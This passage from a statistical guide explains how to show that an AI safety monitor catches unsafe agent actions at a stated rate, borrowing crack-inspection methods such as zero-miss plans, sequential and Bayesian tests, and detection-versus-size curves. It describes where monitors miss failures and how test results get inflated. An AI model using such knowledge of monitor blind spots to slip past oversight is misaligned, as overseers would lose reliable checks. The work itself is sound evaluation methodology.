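| Clopper-Pearson | 29 out of 29 | 4.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 28 out of 28 | 5.2% |
| Wilson | 25 out of 25 | 7.2% |
| Normal approximation or bootstrap | 1 out of 1 | 90% |

The Bayesian result is a valid calculation of a different quantity, the probability that the detection rate is above 90% if all rates were equally likely beforehand. The Wilson bound is an approximation, and here its actual confidence is lower than stated.

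### The 29-out-of-29 test in crack inspection

Aerospace engineers have used the zero-miss plan for decades. Generazio traces it to work by Yee and colleagues in 1976 and Rummel in 1982 on grouping inspection results by flaw size. Engineers came to accept 29 out of 29 as a way to meet a 1985 standard from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and a 2006 agency-wide standard. The current edition is *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (August 2023).

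NASA calls this test the point estimate method and uses it for inspections outside its list of standard procedures. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) write in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* that this applies to critical metal parts of spacecraft that carry people. In *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration*, Koshti (2017) describes the usual set as 29 flaws of the same size, within some tolerance. He treats the design of the set as a compromise between making the flaws as small as possible and giving a capable inspector an acceptable chance of passing.

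A 90% detection rate can be enough for a spacecraft because the inspection is only one layer of protection. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* explains that designers assume a flaw of the reliably detectable size is present even if the inspector found nothing, and the structure has to tolerate it. For commercial aircraft, where the limit on catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, a single inspection may reduce the risk by only a factor of ten. A company that relies on its monitor alone has no other protection against the failures the monitor misses.

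Even 29 flaws can be hard to obtain. Koshti and colleagues say this is true of many NASA applications, and they propose a test that needs fewer. It applies when the instrument records the strength of a signal rather than just a hit or a miss, and their tables cover sets of 10 to 30 flaws. Signal strength adds information because a simple count treats a signal that barely crosses the threshold the same as one that exceeds it tenfold. The smaller number of flaws depends on an assumption about how the signals are distributed. When the guidebook appeared, NASA allowed the method only with case-by-case approval. Testers could try something similar with a monitor that gives each transcript a suspicion score, but they would have to check that the scores follow the assumed distribution at the low end, where the misses are.

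Engineers who need to know how detection changes with crack size prefer to fit a detection curve across a range of sizes. AFGROW objects that a test at one size doesn't show how steeply detection rises with size. An inspector who never misses a crack of that size can still claim only a 90% detection rate at 95% confidence after 29 hits, and one with a true rate of 99.5% fails the test about one time in seven. Repeating the test at six sizes would take 174 cracks, whereas the usual minimum for fitting a whole curve to hits and misses is 60. Engineers in the 1970s tried calculating separate binomial results for narrow bands of crack size, but they gave up because every band needed enough cracks of its own, according to AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*.

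### Retesting until the detector passes

The 4.7% risk applies to one attempt. If a monitor with a detection rate of exactly 90% takes the 29-case test up to three times, with new planted failures each time, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.047)³ = 13.5%

With ten attempts, the chance is 38%. It is the same if ten such monitors each take the test once and the company announces only the one that passed. Anyone who sees only the final 29 out of 29 can't tell either case from an honest first pass.

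Repeat attempts are common among human inspectors. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, reports that the pass rate for experienced, certified inspectors on their first attempt at a realistic demonstration test is rarely above 50%. Retesting is fair if the test plan accounts for it. A company that wants to allow three attempts and keep 95% confidence overall can require the monitor to catch all 39 of 39 planted failures in a single attempt, since a monitor that detects 90% of failures then has a 4.8% chance of passing at least one of the three.

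Normal practice allows one kind of retest. As ASTM describes the point estimate method, an inspector who misses one of the 29 flaws may get 17 more, and passes by finding all 17. The final score of 45 out of 46 matches the plan that allows one miss, but this procedure is easier to pass than a fixed test of 46, because an inspector who finds the first 29 doesn't have to face the last 17. An inspector with a 90% detection rate finds all of the first 29 flaws 4.7% of the time, and misses exactly one and then finds the next 17 another 2.5% of the time. The total is 7.2%, so the procedure has about 93% confidence instead of 95%. If the testers add a third stage and also accept two misses in 61, the same inspector passes 9.0% of the time.

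A small change to the first stage fixes this. The company could start with 33 planted failures and pass the monitor if it finds them all. If the monitor misses exactly one, the company uses 17 more and passes it only if it finds all 17. A monitor that detects 90% of failures would pass 5.0% of the time, just within the limit, and the test uses at most 50 transcripts.

Running the detector again on the same cases adds even less. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* warns against inspecting 29 cracks twice and counting them as 58. The US Department of Defense, in *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), illustrates the error with a barrel of red and green apples. Someone draws one apple, and five inspectors agree that it is red. The four repeat inspections are evidence about the inspectors' consistency, but add nothing to what the first showed about the share of red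 apples in the barrel. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, running it twice would turn 29 hits into 58 and raise the calculated bound from 90% to 95% with no new evidence.

### Discarding misses and tuning on the test cases

After a miss, engineers often read the transcript and decide that the test case was unfair, perhaps because the command that should have deleted the backup had a typo and would have done nothing. Some cases are flawed in this way, and it is reasonable to remove them, but nobody examines the hits as critically.

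Suppose the company finds an excuse to replace a missed transcript with a new one. If it allows itself one replacement, a monitor with a 90% detection rate will score 29 out of 29 in 18% of tests. With up to two replacements, it will do so in 39%. The company can avoid this by checking every planted failure before the test. If doubts arise later, someone who doesn't know the monitor's verdicts can review all the cases, and the company can remove faulty ones whether they were hits or misses. The Department of Defense advises testers to carry out every planned inspection and, if equipment breaks down partway through, to find the cause and repeat that entire part of the test.

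Tuning is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary improvement. In the invented first test, the monitor missed 4 of 50 planted failures. An engineer adds the four missed commands to the monitor's prompt as examples and runs the same 50 transcripts again. The monitor now finds all 50, and the formula gives a lower bound of 94.2%. But the engineer chose the changes to fix the misses on these transcripts, so the new score is no evidence of how the monitor handles a command nobody has thought of. Its true detection rate may have risen to 97% or stayed where it was.

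In a non-binding handbook, the Department of Defense gives crack inspectors similar guidance. It warns against tuning an inspection procedure for a high score and advises contractors to keep the specimens unfamiliar to both the inspectors and the inspection system. Contractors may practise on a small separate training set. After the demonstration, they should not change the settings without another demonstration. If the system fails, they should identify possible causes and propose a remedy and a new test plan. The company can therefore use the 50 old transcripts to improve the monitor, but it needs a new set of planted failures to test the result.

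Choosing a threshold can be an exception. Suppose the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, and the company commits in advance to setting the threshold at the lowest score among 29 new planted failures. The monitor will necessarily flag all 29, but the company can still claim a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence if it changes nothing else about the monitor. The claim is false only if all 29 scores lie in the top 90% of scores for such failures, which again has a probability of 0.9^29, or 4.7%. This threshold may be so low that the monitor flags most ordinary transcripts, so the company still has to measure the false-alarm rate on clean cases after setting the threshold.

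## Giving a good detector a fair chance of passing

The 29-case test rarely passes a weak monitor, but it also fails many good ones. A detector's pass probability is its chance of passing the test, given its true detection rate. If the test allows no misses, this is the detection rate raised to the power of the number of planted failures. A monitor that finds 95% of unsafe actions satisfies the company's claim of more than 90%, yet it finds all 29 only 23% of the time. A monitor that finds 98% passes 56% of the time, and one that finds 99% passes 75% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a monitor would need a detection rate of about 99.6%.

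Larger plans that allow a few misses are much fairer to good monitors.

| Plan | Pass probability at a true rate of 95% | At 97% | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 cases, no misses | 23% | 41% | 56% | 75% |
| 46 cases, 1 miss | 32% | 60% | 77% | 92% |
| 61 cases, 2 misses | 41% | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 76 cases, 3 misses | 47% | 81% | 93% | 99% |

A pass under any of the four plans shows with 95% confidence that the monitor meets the 90% target. The only benefit of the extra cases is a lower risk of failing a good monitor. That risk matters because a company whose monitor narrowly fails will be tempted to keep retesting it.

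### Choosing the cases and the allowed misses together

To choose a plan, the company needs the target rate, the confidence level, the detection rate it expects the monitor to reach, and the pass probability it wants at that expected rate. Suppose it expects 98% and wants at least a 90% chance of passing. For each number of allowed misses, the company finds the smallest test that gives 95% confidence, then calculates the pass probability at 98% detection by adding up the chances of each acceptable number of misses. Allowing two misses in 61 cases gives 88%, which is slightly too low. Allowing three misses in 76 cases gives 93%, so this is the smallest plan that meets both requirements.

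| Misses in 76 cases | Chance at a true rate of 90% | Chance at a true rate of 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| Pass (3 or fewer) | 4.7% | 93.4% |

The number of planted failures needed depends heavily on the detection rate the company expects. If it expected only 95%, it would need about 240 for the same 90% chance of passing. If it plans for 98% but the monitor's true rate is still the 92% it scored in the first test, the monitor has only a 13% chance of passing the 76-case test.

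In acceptance sampling, the producer's risk is the chance of failing a good product, and the consumer's risk is the chance of passing a bad one. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% as the standard value for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk. The company's plan swaps these values, allowing at most a 5% chance of passing a monitor at the target rate and up to a 10% chance of failing one that is as good as expected. This makes sense for a safety claim because passing a weak monitor is usually the more serious mistake.

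A company that borrows a test plan from industry should also check which side has the burden of proof. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from RAC, a reliability centre of the US Department of Defense, describes a test that assumes a device has the required 90% reliability unless the results are clearly worse. The test accepts the device outright if at least 16 of 20 units survive. A device with 90% reliability passes this stage 96% of the time, but a device with 80% reliability still passes 63% of the time. Such a test is fair to the manufacturer but would be useless for demonstrating that a monitor finds more than 90% of failures.

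Pass probability also matters in tests of the AI system itself. Kaur distinguishes between certifying one model's harm rate and comparing two models, and calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 harmless outputs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 299 harmless outputs in a row. Giving that model an 80% chance of certification would take nearly 2,000 prompts. Comparing models still takes more prompts than certifying one, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the published figures.

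### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

In the 76-case test, a monitor that misses four of the first ten failures has already failed, and the company can stop there without affecting the test's confidence level. Passing a monitor early is harder to justify, because a good start can be luck. Sequential tests set rules in advance for when to stop early with either result.

The best-known rule is the sequential probability ratio test. It began with a US Navy captain who wanted to know when he could end tests of anti-aircraft fire early, according to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020). The statistician Abraham Wald devised the test in 1943, and the US government kept it secret for part of the war. Wald then published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

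The test compares how well two detection rates explain the results so far. For the invented monitor, these are the 90% target and the expected 98%. A hit is slightly more likely at 98%, by a factor of 0.98/0.90, or 1.089. A miss is five times less likely, since 0.02/0.10 is 0.2. After h hits and m misses, the ratio is therefore

1.089^h × 0.2^m

The monitor passes as soon as the ratio reaches an upper boundary and fails as soon as it drops to a lower one. If α is the accepted chance of passing a 90% monitor and β is the accepted chance of failing a 98% monitor, Wald's usual boundaries are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 10%, they are 18 and 0.105. These formulas are approximate, so a monitor that detects exactly 90% of failures would pass 5.2% of the time. The company can keep both risks within their limits by using 1/α and β instead, which are 20 and 0.1 here.

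Suppose the monitor finds the first 20 planted failures, which raises the ratio to 5.5. The monitor misses the next one and the ratio falls to 1.1, so one miss cancels the evidence from almost 19 hits. The monitor then finds the following 35 failures, the ratio reaches 21.6, and the monitor passes after 56 cases. If it had missed the third and ninth cases instead, the ratio would have dropped to 0.07 and the monitor would have failed after nine cases.

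With these boundaries, a monitor with a detection rate of 98% passes 94% of the time and one with 90% passes 4.5% of the time. These pass rates are very close to those of the fixed plan with 76 cases. But the sequential test needs only about 53 cases on average for the 98% monitor, 30% fewer, and about 31 for the 90% monitor. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same or lower risks of error can need fewer cases on average at either detection rate.

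Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Wald's test to show that a model's success rate on a dangerous task is below a threshold, just as the company must show that its monitor's miss rate is below 10%. They report that when the capability is truly absent, Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. The corresponding case for the company is a monitor that never misses, which passes after 36 cases instead of 76, although it would need only 29 under the zero-miss plan. The size of the saving depends on the fixed test used for comparison, which should have a similar pass probability for the comparison to be fair.

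The savings are larger for very good industrial products. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) puts the maximum saving at 85%, compared with 37% for plans that take one or two samples. It also warns that a sequential test can take longer than the fixed one. This is most likely when the true rate lies between the two rates being compared. For a monitor with a detection rate of 95%, the hits would together raise the ratio about as much as the misses lower it, so the ratio could stay between the boundaries for well over 100 cases.

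The company should therefore set a maximum test length. Wojton and colleagues cite a military handbook that recommends budgeting for the maximum rather than the expected length. If the company counts an undecided test as a fail, the maximum can't raise a weak monitor's chance of passing, but it does lower a good monitor's chance.

ISO considers sequential tests suitable only if each item is expensive to inspect compared with the overheads. Running a monitor on another transcript is usually cheap, so stopping early saves little if the engineers have already written all the planted failures. It saves more if they write realistic failures in small batches during the test, or if an expert has to judge each result. But the experts must then agree on whether each case was a hit before the test can continue, and Wojton and colleagues list slow scoring and disagreements over results among the practical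 difficulties.

### Tests that remain valid whenever one stops

Engineers rarely follow a stopping rule perfectly. They look at the results after 40 cases, run out of money after 60, or find time for another 30 a month later. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how testers of driver-assistance systems extend road tests that have not produced the result they needed. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't allow for such changes. If the company recalculated the bound after each case and stopped as soon as it exceeded 90%, a monitor with a detection rate of exactly 90% would have many chances to pass. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that with no limit on the number of looks, such a procedure is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

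Wald's ratio can solve this problem as well. Imagine that the company starts with one dollar and bets all its money on every case that the monitor is better than 90%. A hit multiplies its money by 1.089 and a miss multiplies it by 0.2. If the true detection rate is exactly 90%, the average factor is

0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the company loses money on average. A result called Ville's inequality states that someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The company can therefore check the ratio after every case, stop for any reason and continue later. If it passes the monitor only when the ratio reaches 20, the test has at least 95% confidence. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process.

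The company no longer needs the lower boundary, since a bad start can't invalidate a later pass. But it has to keep counting the old results. If it started again from one dollar after every bad run, each restart would give a weak monitor another chance to pass, as ordinary retesting does.

The freedom to check results and stop at any point reduces the chance of passing within a fixed budget. With at most 76 cases, a monitor that catches 98% of failures reaches the required ratio of 20 about 84% of the time, compared with a 93% chance of passing under the fixed plan. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes some loss of this kind as a general consequence of unrestricted monitoring and stopping.

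The bet also has to suit the monitor's true rate. When the company bets on 98%, its money tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 95%, so a 94% monitor has about a 50% chance of ever passing, however long the test lasts. The company could bet on 94% from the start, which multiplies its money by 1.044 for a hit and 0.6 for a miss. It could instead use an adaptive version that Zhou and colleagues describe, which re-estimates the rate from the earlier results before each case. Both are valid because the company fixes each bet before it sees the next result.

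If the company bets that the monitor is perfect, each hit multiplies its money by 1/0.9 and a single miss reduces it to zero, so it reaches 20 dollars only after 29 hits in a row, as in the familiar zero-miss test. No test that follows a fixed rule can pass a monitor for a 90% target at 95% confidence with fewer than 29 cases, because a 90% monitor finds 28 out of 28 more often than the 5% of the time that this confidence level allows.

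This limit helps explain a result from Zhou and colleagues, who report that an adaptive audit can reach a rigorous conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Their audits search for groups of cases, each at least 5% of the total, in which an AI system performs below a threshold, and the very short audits are ones that find such a group. In one experiment, a system that extracted information from clinical notes agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. The automated auditor learned to choose cases from the weak categories, which made it faster to show that the system was not reliable everywhere. When the system had no such weakness, the better auditors needed substantially more observations before it could pass. Similarly, demonstrating that a monitor has a high detection rate takes many hits, even though a handful of misses can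 show that it is poor.

Choosing cases in response to earlier results also changes what the test measures. Zhou and colleagues point out that arbitrary sampling can't be used to test average performance. The company may decide when to stop, but to claim a 90% detection rate over all unsafe actions on its list, it still has to draw the cases at random from that list. If its engineers plant easier failures after a miss, the ratio may reach 20 only because the cases became easier.

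UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a related case for flexible testing of AI models, because a fixed number of runs can waste trials on results that are already precise while harder cases remain uncertain. The company can gain some of this flexibility for a pass-or-fail claim without losing its guarantee, as long as it doesn't change the rule for passing.

### Using earlier evidence

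A company that passes a monitor often wants to know the probability that its detection rate really is above 90%. A Bayesian test can provide this if the company specifies a prior. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely. After n hits and no misses, the probability of a rate above 90% is then

1 − 0.9^(n + 1)

This probability is 94.8% for 27 hits out of 27 and 95.3% for 28 out of 28, so the company needs 28 hits with no misses. The uniform prior gives nearly the same answer as the zero-miss plan, but it isn't neutral, because it assumes a 50% chance that the monitor misses more than half of the failures. That would be an odd belief about a monitor that engineers have spent months improving.

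A more optimistic prior can make the test much shorter. Suppose the company uses a prior equivalent to adding 18 hits and no misses to the uniform one. Before the test, this prior has a mean of 95% and gives an 86% probability that the rate is above 90%. After n further hits, that probability is 1 − 0.9^(n + 19), so the company needs 10 hits in 10 cases. If the monitor misses one, the company needs 26 hits in 27 cases, compared with 44 in 45 under the uniform prior.

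The reduction is easy to defend if the 18 hits come from an earlier test of the same monitor, on failures drawn from the same population, because the company is then combining two tests with a total of 28 cases. It could also base a prior on a long record of comparable monitors whose detection rates it later measured accurately.

The case against the optimistic prior is that 10 new cases are too few to check it reliably. A monitor that detects 90% of failures catches all 10 about 35% of the time, and one that detects 80% does so 11% of the time. The prior may be wrong because the monitor has changed since the earlier test, as Mohammadi's judge did after a software update. A company that wants its monitor to pass also has a reason to choose a generous prior.

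One compromise is to give half the weight to the optimistic prior and half to the uniform one, in case the old evidence no longer applies. The monitor then needs to catch 14 out of 14 planted failures. But a monitor with a 90% detection rate still passes this test 23% of the time, so an outsider who doesn't share the company's prior should not treat a pass as a demonstration at 95% confidence.

Stopping early is also a problem in a Bayesian test. If the prior is right, the probability means the same thing whenever the company stops, but a weak monitor's chance of passing increases with each check. Under the uniform prior, a monitor that catches 90% of failures reaches the required probability at case 28 in 5.2% of tests. If the company continues after one miss and checks again at case 45, the monitor's chance of passing rises to 7.9%.

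For an internal decision, such as which of several monitors to develop further, a well-supported prior may be worth the risk. For a claim to customers or a regulator, the company would do better to use its earlier evidence to plan the test and base the claim on the new cases alone. Wojton and colleagues quote the statistician George Barnard, who pointed out in 1946 that wrong guesses in sequential tests affect the amount of work and not the validity of the results. Similarly, if the company plans 76 cases because it wrongly expects a 98% detection rate, it may waste the effort of writing them, but a monitor with a 90% rate still has less than a 5% chance of passing.

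## When detection depends on the size of the failure

The detection rate from a pass-or-fail test is an average over the planted failures, so it depends on how many of them are large and easy to find.

Suppose the monitor's chance of flagging a transcript in the invented example depends on how many of the agent's steps show the unsafe action. An agent can delete a backup with a single command, or it can spend 20 steps searching for backups, changing their permissions and deleting them one at a time. With x such steps, the monitor's detection rate is x²/(x² + 16).

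| Steps that show the unsafe action | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 12 | 90% |
| 16 | 94% |
| 32 | 98% |

If the engineers plant 25 failures of 12 steps and 25 of 16 steps, the monitor finds 92% of them on average, which was its score in the company's first test. If they plant ten failures each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, it finds 50%.

Detection also depends on size in real detectors. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, tested a neural network on 239 photographs of cracks of known length. The network missed about 10% of the cracks overall. But according to the curve they fitted, it finds only about 52% of cracks that are 10 mm long, and its detection rate reaches 90% at a length of about 117 mm.

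The mix of sizes can even decide which of two detectors looks better. Kompanets and colleagues compared their network with a published curve for human inspectors, using simulated bridges. When the cracks had an average length of 118 mm, the network left 9% of the total crack length undetected and the inspectors left 12%. When the average was 372 mm, the network left 4% and the inspectors 2%. (The inspectors' curve came from cracks no longer than about 137 mm, so their advantage on long cracks is partly an extrapolation.)

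### The logistic detection curve

Testers can avoid this problem by estimating the detection rate at each size instead of a single average. The usual model for hits and misses is the logistic curve:

log(POD / (1 − POD)) = b0 + b1 × size

POD is the probability of detection at a given size, and POD / (1 − POD) is the odds of a hit. Solving for POD gives an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

POD = exp(b0 + b1 × size) / (1 + exp(b0 + b1 × size))

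The number b1 determines how steeply the curve rises. The detection rate is 50% at size a50 = −b0/b1 and 90% at size a90 = (2.197 − b0)/b1. The value 2.197 is the natural logarithm of 9, since a 90% detection rate means odds of 9 to 1.

For some detectors, the model fits better with the logarithm of the size than with the size itself. The invented monitor is one of these, with b0 = −2.77 and b1 = 2. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplies its odds of a hit by four. It has a 50% chance of detecting a failure of 4 steps (its a50) and a 90% chance of detecting one of 12 steps (its a90).

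Testers don't know b0 and b1, so they choose the values that make the observed results most likely. To calculate the likelihood, they multiply together one number for each case, which is the curve's detection rate at that size for a hit and one minus that rate for a miss. Suppose the monitor misses a 2-step failure and finds an 8-step one. These two results have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, under the curve in the table, and 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, under a flat curve with a 60% detection rate at every size. The rising curve therefore fits these results better. A computer program searches for the pair of values that gives the highest likelihood across all the cases.

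The estimate of a90 from such a fit is too small about half the time, so engineers report a90/95, a size that would exceed the true a90 in about 95% of similar tests. To calculate it, Kompanets and colleagues keep every pair of b0 and b1 whose log-likelihood is within about 3 of the best pair's, draw the curve for each pair, and take the lowest detection probability at each size. The size at which this lower bound reaches 90% is a90/95.

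Engineers want a cautious figure because, according to the US Department of Defense's handbook, a demonstration should determine the largest crack that a system can miss, not the smallest it can find. A detector misses one in ten failures of size a90 and may miss some that are much larger, so it is too generous to describe a90/95 as the largest crack a system can miss, as people sometimes do.

### How many cases a curve needs

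The most detailed numbers come from *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection* (2012), a report by Annis and Gandossi for ENIQ, a network of European nuclear operators. Annis and Gandossi assumed a true curve with an a50 of 0.2 and an a90 of 0.264, in arbitrary units of crack size, and calculated the a90/95 that a test would typically give.

They first simulated thousands of tests with random hits and misses. With 61 cracks, a90/95 exceeded the true a90 in about 96% of the simulated tests, so the method works roughly as intended. But the simulations were slow and too noisy for fine comparisons, so they switched to a shortcut that counts each crack as both a hit and a miss, weighted by the true probability of each. This gives the typical result directly. With crack sizes spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, the shortcut gave these values.

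| Number of cases | Typical a90/95 | Excess over the true a90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.350 | 33% |
| 45 | 0.326 | 24% |
| 60 | 0.314 | 19% |
| 90 | 0.302 | 14% |
| 120 | 0.295 | 12% |
| 180 | 0.288 | 9% |

In Annis and Gandossi's figures, doubling the cases from 30 to 60 narrows the confidence interval at a90 by 37%, and the next doubling narrows it by another 33%. They describe a sharper contrast, writing that the first doubling effectively halves the width and the next does much less. The absolute gains do get smaller, though, and they conclude that 90 cases are often worthwhile but that more are often not worth the cost.

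Annis and Gandossi recommend a minimum of 60 cases, which is also the Department of Defense's figure for hit-or-miss data. That figure was previously based only on experience, and one aim of their study was to justify it. Their simulations support it only partly. The typical a90/95 improves smoothly from 30 cases to 180, with no marked change at 60. The stronger argument for the minimum is that small tests sometimes produce no usable curve. With 31 cases, the fit broke down in about 0.4% of the simulated tests. But the simulated sizes were centred exactly on the true a50, and Annis and Gandossi report that breakdowns are much more common in practice, where the true a50 is unknown.

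### Where to put the cases

The sizes matter at least as much as the number. These are the typical results for 60 cases on the same true curve.

| Range of planted sizes | Detection rates in that range | Typical a90/95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 to 0.23 | 26% to 74% | 0.386 |
| 0.13 to 0.27 | 8% to 92% | 0.324 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 3% to 97% | 0.314 |
| 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.2% to 99.8% | 0.317 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.1% to 50% | 0.392 |
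| 0.20 to 0.40 | 50% to 99.9% | 0.313 |

Thirty planted failures spread over the whole curve of detection rate against failure size give a better result than 60 bunched in the middle or 60 that are all too small.

Results that testers could have predicted carry little information. If the monitor finds a 32-step failure, nearly every plausible curve would make that hit likely, so it does little to distinguish between them. For a logistic curve, the information that a case provides about the log-odds at its own size is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its detection rate. This product is 0.25 at a detection rate of 50% but only 0.01 at 99%, so it takes about 25 cases at 99% to provide as much information as one at 50%.

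On that measure alone, testers should plant only failures with a detection rate of 50%. But they also need to estimate how steep the curve is, which they can't do with failures of nearly the same size. Failures with detection rates of about 8% or 92% are the most informative about steepness. Annis and Gandossi recommend an even spread of sizes with detection rates from about 3% to 97%, which provides both kinds of information.

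Testers don't know the curve in advance, so they will somewhat misplace the range of failure sizes. Annis and Gandossi found that too wide a range does less harm than too narrow a one. Their figures also show that the typical a90/95 gets much worse when the planted failures are too small, but not when they are too large. In the last row of the table, however, the detector misses only about 6 of the 60 cases on average, so the test provides little data about the lower half of the curve, and an unlucky test may contain too few misses to fit a curve at all.

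### Compared with a test at a single size

When all the failures in a 29-out-of-29 test are the same size, a pass supports the claim only for that size. The testers can extend the claim to larger failures only if they assume that the detector finds them at least as often. Under that assumption, the chosen size is an upper 95% confidence bound on a90, as a90/95 is.

If the testers have already chosen a size, this test needs relatively few cracks. On Annis and Gandossi's true curve, an inspector finds 98% of cracks of size 0.313 and would therefore pass the 29-crack test at that size 56% of the time. In their simulations with 61 cracks of different sizes, about 55% of the tests gave an a90/95 no larger than 0.313. The single-size test is about as likely to demonstrate 90% detection at this size with half as many cracks, and it doesn't assume a logistic curve.

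Choosing the size is difficult. At 0.28, the same inspector passes only 17% of the time. At 0.36, the inspector passes 89% of the time, but a pass there demonstrates less. A failed test gives testers little guidance on which size to try next. With a curve, testers don't have to guess, because they read the demonstrated size off the result. They also get estimates for the small failures, which the single-size test leaves out. The single-size test therefore suits a company whose claim specifies a minimum size, while the curve suits one that wants to learn what its monitor misses.

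Larger failures can be harder to detect. Kompanets and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation for their network's weaker results on long cracks, that it may classify a very long crack as background because the photograph has to include so much of the structure. A monitor that looks for steps unlike the rest of the transcript could have a similar weakness, because no step stands out when most of them belong to the unsafe action. A logistic curve can't rise and then fall, so it would miss this drop in detection, as the single-size test would.

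### Curves that level off and fits that fail

The logistic curve also assumes that the detection rate approaches 100% for very large failures and 0% for very small ones. Many detectors have a ceiling, because they miss some failures for reasons unrelated to size. Annis and Gandossi cite nuclear studies that assumed upper limits of 99.5% for ultrasonic inspection and 99.9% for radiography. A monitor that read only the second half of each transcript would have a much lower ceiling. A detector can also have a floor, since a monitor that flags 2% of clean transcripts will flag about 2% of those with a barely visible failure.

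A curve with both limits is

POD = floor + (ceiling − floor) × L

where L is the ordinary logistic curve. Testers who leave out a real ceiling can get an a90 that doesn't exist. Suppose the invented monitor has a ceiling of 88%, so all the detection rates in the first table shrink by 12%. Its rate is then 44% at 4 steps and 83% at 16. An ordinary logistic curve through these two points reaches 90% at about 26 steps, although the monitor never finds 90% of failures at any size.

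Testing very large failures can reveal a ceiling on the detection rate, but these failures provide the least information if there is no ceiling. A few are not enough, since a monitor with a 95% ceiling will find all of 15 very large failures 46% of the time. Ruling out a ceiling of 90% or lower takes 29 detections with no misses, as in any zero-miss plan. Annis and Gandossi recommend checking the results against the fitted curve, because misses at sizes where the curve is close to 100% mean that the fitted model is wrong.

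The fit sometimes fails. If the monitor misses every failure of up to 4 steps and finds every failure of 5 or more, the best-fitting curve is a vertical jump, so the program keeps increasing b1 without settling on a value. In small tests, a few lucky hits on small failures and unlucky misses on large ones can also produce a curve that slopes downwards.

*Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) shows how too few cases can distort a bound. In an experiment with ten crack sensors, the lower bound on the detection rate rose to 99.0% at a crack length of about 3.1 mm, then fell for longer cracks. The sensors differed so much that the model left a 1.7% probability that a sensor's signal would weaken as the crack grew. Two other experiments, with 13 and 19 sensors, did not have this problem, but their sensors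 also varied less.

### Graded signals and growing failures

If a crack detector records the strength of its signal, engineers can fit a straight line to signal strength against crack size and calculate how often the signal would exceed the detection threshold:

POD = Φ((b0 + b1 × size − threshold) / σ)

Here b0 and b1 describe the line, σ is the spread of the signals around it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Signal strength carries more information than a hit or a miss, so the Department of Defense sets a minimum of 40 cases for this method, compared with 60 for hit-or-miss data. Xia and colleagues note that going from 40 cracks to 160 would roughly halve the distance between the curve and its lower bound.

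The method requires signals that scatter around the line in a normal distribution with a constant spread. Kompanets and colleagues used a network that gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and they judged that the errors would not be normal. So they converted the scores into hits and misses with a threshold of 0.01, which was low enough to limit the misses but caused false alarms in 20% of the images. A monitor's suspicion scores could have the same problem if most of them are close to 0 or 1.

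Xia and colleagues describe another way to use fewer cases, designed for sensors permanently attached to a structure. A crack grows underneath the sensor, and the engineers record its length when the sensor first detects it. The detection rate at a given length is the share of cracks that the sensor has detected by the time they reach that length, and a90/95 is an upper bound on the 90th percentile of the recorded lengths. Their experiments used only 10 to 19 cracks.

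The saving requires a stronger assumption about the distribution of these lengths. For one set of 19 cracks, a90/95 ranged from 1.6 mm to 2.5 mm under four distributions that the data couldn't rule out. Another distribution, which fitted poorly, gave 6.9 mm. Xia and colleagues suggest choosing the distribution with the largest a90/95 if there is no physical reason to prefer another.

A company could copy this method by extending an unsafe action one step at a time and noting when the monitor first flags the transcript. But each extra version gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If the monitor flags 2% of clean transcripts and its errors are independent, it has an almost 50% chance of raising at least one false alarm across 32 versions. Its errors on nearly identical transcripts are probably not independent, which would lower that chance, but the company would still have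 to run the same series of checks on clean transcripts to measure it.

### What can serve as size for an AI failure

The size of a crack can be its length, which anyone can measure. The Department of Defense asks that any other measure of size also have an explicit definition and an unambiguous value, and that failures with similar values produce similar responses from the detector. AI failures have several possible measures of size, and the best choice depends on what the detector examines.

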